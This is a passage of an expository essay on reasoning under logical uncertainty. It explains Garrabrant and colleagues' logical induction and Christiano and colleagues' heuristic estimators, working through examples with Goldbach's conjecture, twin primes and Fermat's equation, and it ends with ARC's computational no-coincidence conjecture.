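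Mercier and colleagues also rule out functions that a program can approximate only from one side, with guarantees such as "the probability is at least 0.6". Such guarantees would make P computable, because a lower bound on the probability of "not A" gives an upper bound on the probability of A.

They do not think a limit-computable function is accessible enough for Putnam's purposes. Statisticians also rely on methods that are guaranteed to be right only in the long run, but they usually know something about how quickly those methods converge, and here there is no such information. A program might print 0.9 for a sentence a billion times and then change to 0.1, with no sign that this was the last change.

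A computable P must therefore break at least one of the two remaining requirements. A computable P that ignores logic altogether is easy to find, but Mercier and colleagues see little point in using a logical language for that. They suggest requiring only that B has credence 1 given both A and "A implies B", so that people who have learned both can conclude B without already knowing every theorem. They leave open whether this requirement yields an interesting computable function.

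One could also treat the program's successive guesses as a person's credences on successive days. These credences are incoherent at first and become coherent only in the limit. Garber considered a similar model, in which people aim for coherence as they learn more logic, but he rejected it partly because it gave too little guidance on how to change credences along the way. Garrabrant and colleagues try to supply that guidance by treating credences as market prices.

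## Logical induction: beliefs as market prices

Under the traditional betting argument, credences are irrational if they allow a sure loss, even if nobody could have found the losing bet. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. They treat a reasoner's credences on successive days as prices, and require that no bettor with limited computing power could keep making money from them forever. This gives a standard for judging credences that are still incoherent, which the laws of probability cannot provide.

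### Theorems, shares and prices

The framework starts with a *deductive process*, a program that releases theorems day by day. D_n is the finite list of theorems released by day n, and later lists keep every earlier theorem. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a public database.

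A share in a sentence A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if it is false. A *market* is a program that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day. The price of A on day n, P_n(A), is also the reasoner's credence in A. If G is Goldbach's conjecture and P_n(G) is 0.9, anyone can buy or sell shares in G for 90 cents on day n. A seller receives the price now and owes $1 if the sentence is true.

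A *trader* is a program that produces a strategy for each day. The strategy lists which shares to buy or sell and how many, depending on the prices up to and including that day. A trader is *efficiently computable* if the number of steps it needs to write down its strategy for day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as 5n² or n¹⁰. This limit prevents the trader from doing very long calculations, such as working out a remote digit of π before betting on it.

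The strategy must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the order. This is necessary because some sentences are about the market itself. One example is "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true, so a share is worth $1 and is underpriced. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so a share is worthless and overpriced. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. A continuous order must pass through zero between buying and selling, so there is a price at which the trader does nothing.

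### What counts as exploiting the market

Shares in an open conjecture may never pay out, so logical induction values them relative to *worlds*. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. A plausible world may still be impossible, though nobody has proved it yet. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value its shares would have there, minus anything it would owe.

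Hardy and Littlewood's two incompatible conjectures show how this works. Suppose each had a price of 0.9. A trader who sold one share in each would receive $1.80. Before 1974, the trader would owe $2 in the plausible worlds where both conjectures were true. Once Hensley and Richards's theorem is in D_n, there are no such worlds. The trader then owes at most $1 and has gained at least 80 cents in every plausible world, without knowing which conjecture is false. If the prices did not change, the trader could repeat the sale every day.

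A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. More exactly, let T_i be its trades on day i, and let W(T_1 + … + T_n) be its net worth in world W after day n. It exploits the market if the set of values

{W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

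The criterion allows the reasoner to lose money. A trader may win a million dollars from a logical inductor, as long as its winnings eventually stop growing.

### A trader that punishes cheap theorems

Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be theorems that are easy to write down but hard to prove. Suppose that, for every n, φ_n trades at 80 cents on day n and its proof appears on day 10^n.

A trader might buy one share in φ_n on every day n. By day 1,000 it has spent $800, but the deductive process has released only φ_1, φ_2 and φ_3. In a plausible world where all the others are false, its net worth is −$797. Although each bet is good, the trader does not exploit the market, because its possible losses keep growing.

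A patient trader holds only one unproven share at a time. It buys φ_1 on day 1 and waits until day 10, when the proof makes the share worth $1 in every plausible world. Then it buys φ_10, whose proof appears on day 10^10, and continues in the same way. Its net worth never falls below −80 cents, and each proof adds 20 cents. After k proofs and one more purchase, its net worth is at least 0.2k − 0.8 dollars, which grows without limit as k increases, so the trader exploits the market.

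The actual proof adjusts this argument. The trader's strategy must be continuous, so it buys a fraction of a share that grows as the price falls. The trader also has too little time each day to check everything in D_n, so it may detect a proof late, but it eventually does.

The same argument works for any fixed price below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result *provability induction*. In a logical inductor, for every efficiently computable sequence of theorems,

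P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n grows.

If PA refutes every sentence in the sequence, the prices approach 0 instead. Prices can therefore become accurate long before proofs are found. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, PA proves each of its instances, including the claim that 10^(10^n) is the sum of two primes. That claim is short enough to write down on day n, and its price on day n approaches 1 as n grows, although checking it by known methods would take vastly longer.

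However, the patient trader does not earn its third 20 cents until day 10^(10^10). Exploitation depends on how much a trader can gain in total, not on how fast. The criterion therefore requires the market to correct its prices eventually, but not by any particular day.

### An algorithm that meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm merges all the efficiently computable traders into one trader and sets prices that this trader cannot exploit.

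1. **List the traders.** No program can tell in general which programs run in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore lists pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that has not produced a valid strategy within its limit makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere in the list, and the first n take part on day n.

2. **Limit their budgets.** Each trader appears in many versions, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A version with a budget of b dollars scales down its trades so that it cannot lose more than b in any plausible world. If the original trader never risks as much as b, its trades stay the same.

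3. **Combine them.** The algorithm multiplies the trades of the kth trader with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds everything up. All the versions together can lose at most $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combination would too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit and lose at most $2 on the rest. For the tenth trader with a $3 budget, the fraction is 1/8,192, or about $122 of every million.

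4. **Set the prices.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the combination has almost nothing to gain.

To illustrate the last step, suppose that only two traders have orders for G. At a price of p, one orders 2(0.9 − p) shares and the other orders 0.6 − p, where a negative order is a sale. At p = 0.8, the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so their combined order is zero.

With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. The proof that suitable prices exist uses a function that adds to each price the number of shares the combination would order, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. This function is continuous because the strategies are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the combination can only buy shares for $1 or sell them for nothing, and neither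 trade makes a profit in any world.

These ideal prices may not be rational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combination can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Its total gain over all days is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. The combination does not exploit the market, so no efficiently computable trader does.

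The price of a conjecture is thus a compromise among programs, none of which needs to understand the conjecture. The deductive process could even refer to sentences by number and release only facts such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true". Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede in a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), that the way the algorithm revises its credences is not very transparent. Unlike Crane's evidence terms, these prices do not record which argument supports a claim.

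### How the prices behave in the long run

The theorems in this part hold for every logical inductor, however it works inside, provided that PA is consistent.

The price of each sentence A converges to a limit, P_∞(A). If the price of G fell below 50 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 10 cents per cycle and never risking more than 50 cents.

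The limiting prices obey the three laws of coherence, so every theorem of PA has a limiting price of 1. The daily prices also reflect some logical relations. Suppose that for each n, PA proves that exactly one of ten sentences is true, such as the ten claims about the value of a digit. Then the sum of the ten prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the digit is still too hard to compute.

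**Learned frequencies.** Let φ_n be the claim that the 10^n-th digit of π is 7. Our earlier claim D, about the 10^100th digit, is φ_100. Suppose that about a tenth of these claims are true, and that no efficient method can pick out a subsequence in which the proportion is different, even with the help of the market's prices. Then

P_n(φ_n) → 1/10.

If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares and would gain an average of 5 cents on each.

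The exact condition uses weights. A method assigns each claim φ_i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the weights must have an infinite sum. Let t_i be 1 if φ_i is a theorem and 0 if PA refutes it. The sequence is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if, for every such method that an efficient program can express in terms of the market's prices,

(w_1t_1 + … + w_nt_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n) → p.

Nobody has proved that the digits of π meet this condition. Garrabrant and colleagues use digits at positions far beyond 10^n, which makes the assumption safer. They cannot use the nth digit, because a trader can compute it in polynomial time.

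**Calibration.** In an efficiently computable sequence of decidable claims, infinitely many may be priced near 0.8 on their own day (day n for the nth claim). If the proportion of these that are true converges, its limit is near 0.8.

The proportion of true claims need not settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in a cluster are all true if a certain remote digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each claim. A completed cluster always makes up more than 90% of the claims so far, so the proportion of true claims keeps swinging between more than 90% and less than 10%. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion comes close to the price again and again.

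**Non-dogmatism** means that if PA neither proves nor refutes A, then P_∞(A) is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of A instead fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5 and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for no more than $1 in total. Since PA does not refute A, there is always a plausible world in which A is true and each of those shares is worth $1.

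### Prices for claims about prices

PA can describe computer programs, including the one that computes the market's prices, so these prices can themselves be the subject of sentences. To state what a market expects of its own future prices, Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of a quantity X between 0 and 1 as an average of n prices:

E_n(X) = [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + … + P_n(X > (n − 1)/n)] / n.

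Let X be the price that φ_n will have on some later day f(n), such as day 2^n. They prove that, for every efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

P_n(φ_n) − E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n)) → 0.

In the long run, today's price matches today's expectation of the later price. For example, a price of 0.6 today is consistent with a 62.5% chance that the later price will be 0.9 and a 37.5% chance that it will be 0.1, because 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. It is not consistent with near certainty that the price will rise to 0.9. Similarly, a mathematician who is sure that next year's work will make her confident in a conjecture should already be confident in it.

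A related theorem, *self-trust*, is roughly that today's credence in φ_n, given that its later price will be above p, is at least p. For example, a market that now prices a sentence at 0.2 would still give it at least about 0.95 on the condition that its later price will exceed 0.95.

This would fail for sentences about their own prices if the theorem used the sharp condition "above p". Let φ_n be "The price of φ_n on day f(n) will be below 0.5". Given that the later price will be 0.5 or more, φ_n is certainly false, so today's credence in it should be close to 0, not at least 0.5. The theorem instead uses a condition that applies gradually as the later price rises past p. If each sentence in a sequence states that its own price on day n is below 0.8, those prices approach 0.8 so closely that no efficient trader can make money by guessing which side of 0.8 they will fall on.

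### Goldbach's conjecture on a given day

Logical induction's guarantees about the price of Goldbach's conjecture depend on whether PA can prove or disprove it. In the table, f can be any computable function that grows without limit, however fast.

| Status of Goldbach's conjecture, G | Limiting price of G | Price on day n of "G has no counterexample up to f(n)" |
|---|---|---|
| PA proves it | 1 | approaches 1 |
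| PA refutes it | 0 | approaches 0 |
| PA does neither | strictly between 0 and 1 | approaches 1 |

If G is undecidable in PA, it is true, because PA could verify any counterexample. For any fixed bound, the market's price for the claim that there is no counterexample up to that bound approaches 1, but its price for G does not. The limiting prices therefore violate the Gaifman condition. No computable market can have limiting prices that are coherent and also satisfy this condition.

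Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is undecidable, but the consistency of PA is known to be. Like Goldbach's conjecture, it is a claim about every number n, in this case that no proof of n symbols leads to a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A logical inductor's price for "PA has no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows, while its price for "PA is consistent" converges to a limit below 1.

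The value of the limit is also open when G is undecidable. Garrabrant and colleagues show that P_∞(G) is at least C × 2^(−κ) and at most 1 minus the same amount, where κ is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints G. They prove only that some positive constant C works, so these bounds are consistent with a limit of either 0.9 or 0.2.

The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about the price on a particular day. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, because traders can gain only a limited amount on those days. One could set the price of Goldbach's conjecture to 0.01, or to 0.99, for every day of the next trillion years without violating the criterion.

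The same is true of the claim about the 10^100th digit of π. Learned frequencies require that for any margin, there is a day N after which the price of every φ_n on day n is within that margin of 1/10. Nothing ensures that N is less than 100. The theorem gives a reason to use 1/10 for remote digits in general, much as MacFie's scoring does, but a market that prices D at 0.97 on day 100 can still be a logical inductor. Eventually the deductive process computes the digit, and the price goes to 0 or 1.

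This tolerance means that a logical inductor could have priced Pólya's conjecture about prime factors at 0.95 in 1957. After Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, its price would eventually have had to fall to 0, and a trader who had sold one share at 0.95 would have made 95 cents. The market's loss is finite, so a logical inductor can be misled by good evidence, which Crane's rules do not permit.

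A logical inductor cannot be misled in the same way forever. Suppose that an efficient program could list infinitely many conjectures that had each passed many checks, that PA could settle them all, and that 80% were true, with no efficient way to tell which. If their prices stayed at 95 cents, a trader could sell shares a few at a time and gain an average of 15 cents on each, so the prices would have to approach 80 cents. This makes precise the appeal to track records that Crane and Wilhelm described. But mathematicians have only a short list of such claims, and it is still unclear which list Goldbach's conjecture belongs on. The criterion applies to all the lists, but only in the long run.

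Corfield raised a similar concern in the comments on Yuan's post. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm cannot concentrate on a particular claim, so Corfield expected little help from it in explaining what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. This was the question that interested him most, and he thought analogy was central to it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of Garrabrant's co-authors, replied that a logical inductor does detect some analogies. If an efficient program can list two sequences of hard claims that usually match in truth value, the prices of corresponding claims will converge, except where there is a better way to predict one of them.

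The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies consist of two such sequences, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. He added that if mathematicians have a procedure for repeatedly making accurate guesses, a trader could presumably run it too, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate. This is plausible for a habit of mind that people use repeatedly, but it doesn't help much with the analogy between Weil's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, which is a single pair of claims.

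In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than a fixed bound. Garrabrant and colleagues begin their paper by asking how much this should raise one's credence in the twin prime conjecture. A logical inductor's prices may well change when such a theorem appears in D_n, but the criterion does not determine by how much.

### Running time, rates and the choice of traders

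The algorithm is far too slow to use. Each day it searches through lists of prices, and for each list it checks every way of labelling the relevant sentences true or false. The number of labellings can double with each added sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and do not calculate it, because it depends on the order in which one lists the traders and the rational numbers. They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, but practical methods that combine forecasts from many predictors follow the same basic idea.

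A faster algorithm would not remove the uncertainty about when prices become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take any theorem A and any margin ε and return a day after which the price of A stays above 1 − ε. Suppose such a program existed and returned day 1,000,000 for Goldbach's conjecture with a margin of 0.1. If the price on some later day was 0.6, we could conclude that PA does not prove the conjecture. Any sentence that PA does not prove has a limiting price below 1, so a small enough margin would eventually reveal that it is unprovable. Running this test alongside a search for proofs would therefore determine whether PA proves any given sentence, which no program can do.

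The criterion limits traders to polynomial time mainly for convenience, since a sequence that takes polynomial time to write down still does if one skips every other member. Prices that are accurate for the nth theorem on day n are therefore eventually accurate for the (2n)th theorem on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues note that allowing only traders that run in at most about n² steps would make the inductor faster but "dumber", because it could miss patterns that take longer to write down. More powerful traders would make it slower but able to find more patterns. The construction needs only a way to list the traders and the theorems. Continuity is much harder to give up, because without it a sentence about its own price might have no stable price.

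The list of traders affects early prices more than later ones. On any day, the algorithm gives a price of 0 to every sentence that its combined trader has no order for, so if none of the first n traders has an order for Goldbach's conjecture or its negation, both have a price of 0 on day n.

Once traders bet on such claims, their positions in the list act like prior probabilities. Suppose one trader bets on every instance of Goldbach's conjecture, and another bets on Gowers's altered version, in which the powers of 2^1,000,000,000 are exceptions. Both have won every bet on the numbers checked so far, so their influence on the price of the claim that 2^1,000,000,000 is the sum of two primes depends on their positions in the list and the sizes of their bets. Someone who thinks Goldbach's version is more natural can put its trader first, but the algorithm also works with the other order. If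 Goldbach's conjecture is true, the second trader will lose money once the deductive process reaches the supposed exceptions, and its budget will limit how much it can bet after that.

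## Heuristic arguments: estimates that new arguments can revise

A logical inductor can learn to rely on a style of argument whose past predictions did well, but the criterion does not consider what the argument says. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start with the argument itself. They want a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best estimate, which further arguments can change. The arguments they have in mind are ordinary deductions except for one kind of step, which they call the presumption of independence:

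E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y], unless an argument shows that X and Y are related.

Here E[X] is the expected value of X. For two events, the rule is that the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that Terence Tao described the same rule in a 2012 blog post. They aim to make it precise enough for a computer to apply.

### Counting twin primes

A heuristic argument can estimate the number of pairs of primes x and x + 2 with x below a million. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, and ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8. So a random x below a million has about a 1/13.8 chance of being prime, and so does x + 2. The chance that both are prime is extremely hard to calculate, but if we presume independence, it is 1/13.8², or about 1/191, which gives an estimate of about 5,239 pairs.

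This estimate uses one figure for the whole range, but smaller numbers are prime more often, so it is better to use 1/ln x for each x. It also treats the primality of x and x + 2 as independent, although the two are related through divisibility. Two independent random numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, which doubles the estimate. The chance that neither of two independent numbers is a multiple of 3 is (2/3)² = 4/9, but for x and x + 2 it is only 1/3, because x has to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. That multiplies the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any larger prime p, the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)².

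| Argument added | Estimated pairs below 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Independence, with density 1/ln 1,000,000 throughout | 5,239 |
| The density at x is 1/ln x | 6,247 |
| x and x + 2 are both odd or both even | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 8,541 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | 8,248 |
| **Actual number** | **8,169** |

The last estimate, the Hardy–Littlewood prediction, is too high by 79, or about 1%. If the pairs were independent events, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about √8,248, or 91.

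A sound argument can make an estimate worse. The argument about odd and even numbers changed the estimate from 1,922 too low to 4,325 too high.

As N increases, the expected number of twin primes up to N grows without limit. If we also treat different pairs as independent, the twin prime conjecture has a probability of 1. But the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 to the claim that x and x + 1 are both prime infinitely often, which is false. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two reasons for doubting an estimate. The number of pairs may be unusually high or low by chance, which the probability reflects, or someone may notice a relationship that the estimate ignored, which the probability doesn't reflect.

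### From expected counterexamples to a general claim

If the expected number of counterexamples to a claim is 0.03, the probability of at least one is at most 0.03, so the claim has a probability of at least 0.97 of being true. Christiano and colleagues work through the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

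For n = 4 and a = 6, with b no larger than a, the six possible sums, 6⁴ + 1⁴ up to 6⁴ + 6⁴, lie between 1,296 and 2,592. That range contains only one fourth power, 7⁴ = 2,401. If the sums and the fourth powers are unrelated, each sum has about a 1/1,296 chance of equalling it, so the expected number of solutions with a = 6 is 6/1,296, or about 0.5%. Larger values of a contribute less and less. Over all values of a, the probability of a solution is 2.8% for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5 and 0.005% for all higher exponents together.

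Further arguments move the 2.8% in both directions:

- Checking a = 6 directly finds no solution, since 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power. The estimate falls to 2.3%.
- Any solution whose terms share a factor comes from a smaller solution, so only terms without a common factor matter. This reduces it to 1.4%.
- Both the sums and the fourth powers are more common near the bottom of each range. This raises it to 1.7%.
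- Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which makes matches likelier. This raises it to 2.2%.

Checking a modest number of further cases lowers the probability of a solution to about 0.01%, because nearly all of the earlier probability came from small numbers.

For n = 3 the method fails badly, giving a probability of 1 that a solution exists, because the expected number of solutions grows without limit, though very slowly. It predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million. There are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time, but the actual reason is that solutions for different values of a are related. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to arise from smaller ones in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability drops from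 1 to 0.

In 1769 Euler conjectured that a similar equation, a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, has no solutions in positive integers. The presumption of independence instead predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies refuted Euler's conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Goldbach's conjecture has much stronger support of this kind. An even number m splits into two positive whole numbers in about m/2 ways, and each part is prime with a chance of about 1/ln m. So m should be the sum of two primes in about m/(2 ln² m) ways, and the chance that it has no such sum is about

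e^(−m/(2 ln² m)).

For m = 100 this is about 9%, so the argument alone would not rule out a small counterexample. For m = 10,000 it is about 2.5 × 10^−26. Once someone has checked every even number up to 10,000, the expected number of remaining counterexamples is less than 10^−23. Corrections for divisibility by small primes only make counterexamples less likely.

On this account, the part of Oliveira e Silva's search above 10,000 provides almost none of the direct support, because a counterexample there was already very unlikely. The search still tests whether the presumption of independence is reliable here. Christiano and colleagues call reasoning from such a test inductive, since it infers from observed cases that others will be similar. They mainly want to formalise deductive reasoning, which works forwards from the definition of a quantity to an estimate of it. They think a deductive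 argument, unlike a large table of successes, can also explain why a claim is true.

### What an estimator has to satisfy

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A *heuristic estimator* takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and always returns a number, Est(Y | Π). It does not look for arguments of its own. To estimate the probability of a claim, one sets Y to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

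*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no information about the digits, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the sixth digit of √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true value of Y, 78.

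The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Estimates are linear, so Est(aX + bY | Π) = a Est(X | Π) + b Est(Y | Π) for constants a and b.
3. Estimates respect proofs. Given a proof that Y is at least 0, the estimate of Y is at least 0, whatever other arguments Π contains.
4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
5. Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
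6. If no argument in Π relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it relates two quantities.

The second and third properties justify the inference Crane wanted, from conjecturing A to conjecturing what A implies. Let g be 1 if the strong Goldbach conjecture is true and 0 if it is false, and define w the same way for the weak conjecture. The subtract-3 proof shows that w − g is at least 0, so an estimator given this proof must estimate w to be at least as high as its estimate of g. The properties do not require logical omniscience, because the estimates need not be ordered this way before the estimator is given the proof. It may even estimate 2 × 2 as something other than 4 until it is given the calculation.

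An estimator can easily satisfy some of the properties and break others. Suppose that an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated for anyone to prove anything more about them. The estimator gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but exactly one of the products is 1 and the others are 0, so the products must add up to 1. A better estimator would give each product 1/4. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

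### Cumulant propagation

Their best attempt estimates the mean output of a simple kind of calculation. The calculation takes independent random inputs from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and adds and multiplies them in a fixed sequence of steps.

The crudest method keeps track only of means and treats the inputs to every multiplication as independent. Take (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are inputs. The first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so the estimate is 0. But both factors contain z₂. Their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is 1. The exact rule for a product is

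E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

so the correct mean is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

Longer products need more than covariances. For three quantities,

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z).

The last term is a *joint cumulant*, the part of the three-way relationship that the means and covariances leave out. Means and covariances are themselves the cumulants of one and two quantities, and there are similar terms for four or more. *Cumulant propagation* goes through the calculation step by step, works out chosen cumulants of each new quantity from those of earlier ones, and sets all the others to 0. An argument is a list of cumulants to track. The method generalises the presumption of independence, since it treats a cumulant as 0 until an argument lists it. Two sets of arguments are easy to combine by tracking every cumulant on either list.

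Unfortunately, the method can produce impossible estimates. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, that Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, and that nobody has calculated Cov(X, Z). Then

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z).

Cumulant propagation sets the unknown covariance of X and Z to 0 and returns −1.2 for the mean of a square, which cannot be negative. Since X and Z are both closely related to Y, they must be related to each other. A more sensible guess for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42.

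For covariances, one can avoid the problem by tracking all of them or by choosing the distribution that fits the known ones and assumes as little else as possible. Both take longer, but not prohibitively. The same problem arises with higher cumulants, and Christiano and colleagues know of no fix that avoids an exponential increase in running time. Replacing every negative estimate of a square with 0 would not help much, because it would discard what the calculation had found and, in its simple form, break linearity.

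### Spurious and selected arguments

An estimator should respond to good arguments without letting bad ones talk it into anything. It is hard to state this requirement, because there is no definition of a spurious argument. Christiano and colleagues therefore use cases in which experts would be astonished by any large revision, such as the number of twin primes below 2^256. The estimator passes the test on such a case if there is a formal version π of the accepted argument for which

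Est(Y | Π) ≈ the accepted estimate, for every set of arguments Π that contains π.

Once π is in the set, no collection of misleading arguments should move the estimate far. A program could pass any finite list of tests if the answers were written into it, so one proposal is to keep some cases secret.

Existing random models of the primes do not meet this standard, because mathematicians decide informally when to apply them and which corrections to make. If one automated the corrections by proving any property of the primes and then treating the primes as a random set with that property, one could support any conclusion by choosing a suitable property.

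The goal matters for number theory because many of its conjectures are supported by such arguments. From a random sample of the 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in the field, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they judged the arguments themselves and had no formal test for spurious ones.

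Arguments can also mislead through selection, even when each one is sound. For example, the sum of a million numbers, half of them 1 and half −1 in no visible pattern, is 0, and so is the initial estimate. If someone presents correct calculations of only the 500,000 terms equal to 1, the estimate rises to 500,000. The estimator has no reason to change its estimates of the other terms, because the calculations are not about them. A person would ask how the presenter had chosen the terms.

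The problem remains even if two opponents take turns. Suppose a third of the numbers are 2 and the rest are −1, so that they again average 0. If one side presents a 2 each time and the other a −1, every exchange adds 1 to the estimate. In a finite sum, the calculations run out. Christiano and colleagues also describe infinite sums with a finite total where such a debate drives the estimate to infinity, and bounded quantities for which selected arguments can move the estimate back and forth forever.

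They conclude that one cannot interpret an estimate from untrusted arguments without some idea of how people selected the arguments, and an estimator of this kind ignores that selection. They hope that only badly behaved quantities cause serious trouble. If the trouble were general, no estimator could pass their test, which they say would call the whole project into question.

### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

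The 2024 paper looks for a further property that would narrow the search. Its starting point is that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Logical inductors have a similar property in the long run, but here the requirement, called *iterated estimation*, is exact. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

Est(Est(Y | Π) | Π′) = Est(Y | Π′).

In the example with square roots, someone who has seen only the first digit estimates the sum at 90.5. Their prediction of their own estimate after seeing the second digit should also be 90.5, even though the answer turns out to be 90. A stronger property, *error orthogonality*, requires that the error in one estimate also not be predictable from the estimator's other estimates. If the estimates of single digits helped predict the error in the estimate of the sum, that estimate should already have used them.

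Christiano and colleagues find two weaknesses in these properties. An estimator might satisfy the first property trivially, by detecting any question about its own later estimate and returning its present one, and nobody knows whether the other properties rule this out. The equations also involve the estimator's own program, so they give little help in writing it.

They therefore tried a more concrete requirement, that errors should average 0 over a known range of problems. This caused difficulties in both of their test cases. For the expected product of several related normal variables, they proved that finding an accurate estimator of a simple linear form is at least as hard as some counting problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. For the permanent, a sum of products of entries in a square table of numbers, they easily found an accurate estimator by fitting a linear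 formula, but its estimates were sometimes negative when every entry was positive. They gave up this approach and left the right formulation open.

### Coincidences in circuits

A heuristic argument can fail, as it did for cubes in Fermat's equation. The hope is that a better argument will then explain the failure. This is close to Gowers's no-coincidence principle, that anything in mathematics that looks like a miracle has an explanation. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center, states this hope as a mathematical conjecture about circuits. Most of the researchers who wrote the two papers on heuristic estimators worked at the centre, which is an AI safety research organisation.

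The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and if the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1/2ⁿ chance of giving such an output. With n = 10, the expected number that do so is 1,024, and the chance that none does is about e^−1,024, or less than 1 in 10^444. Some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit, but they have it for an obvious reason.

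The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts every circuit with the property when given some reasonably short advice suited to that circuit, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given.

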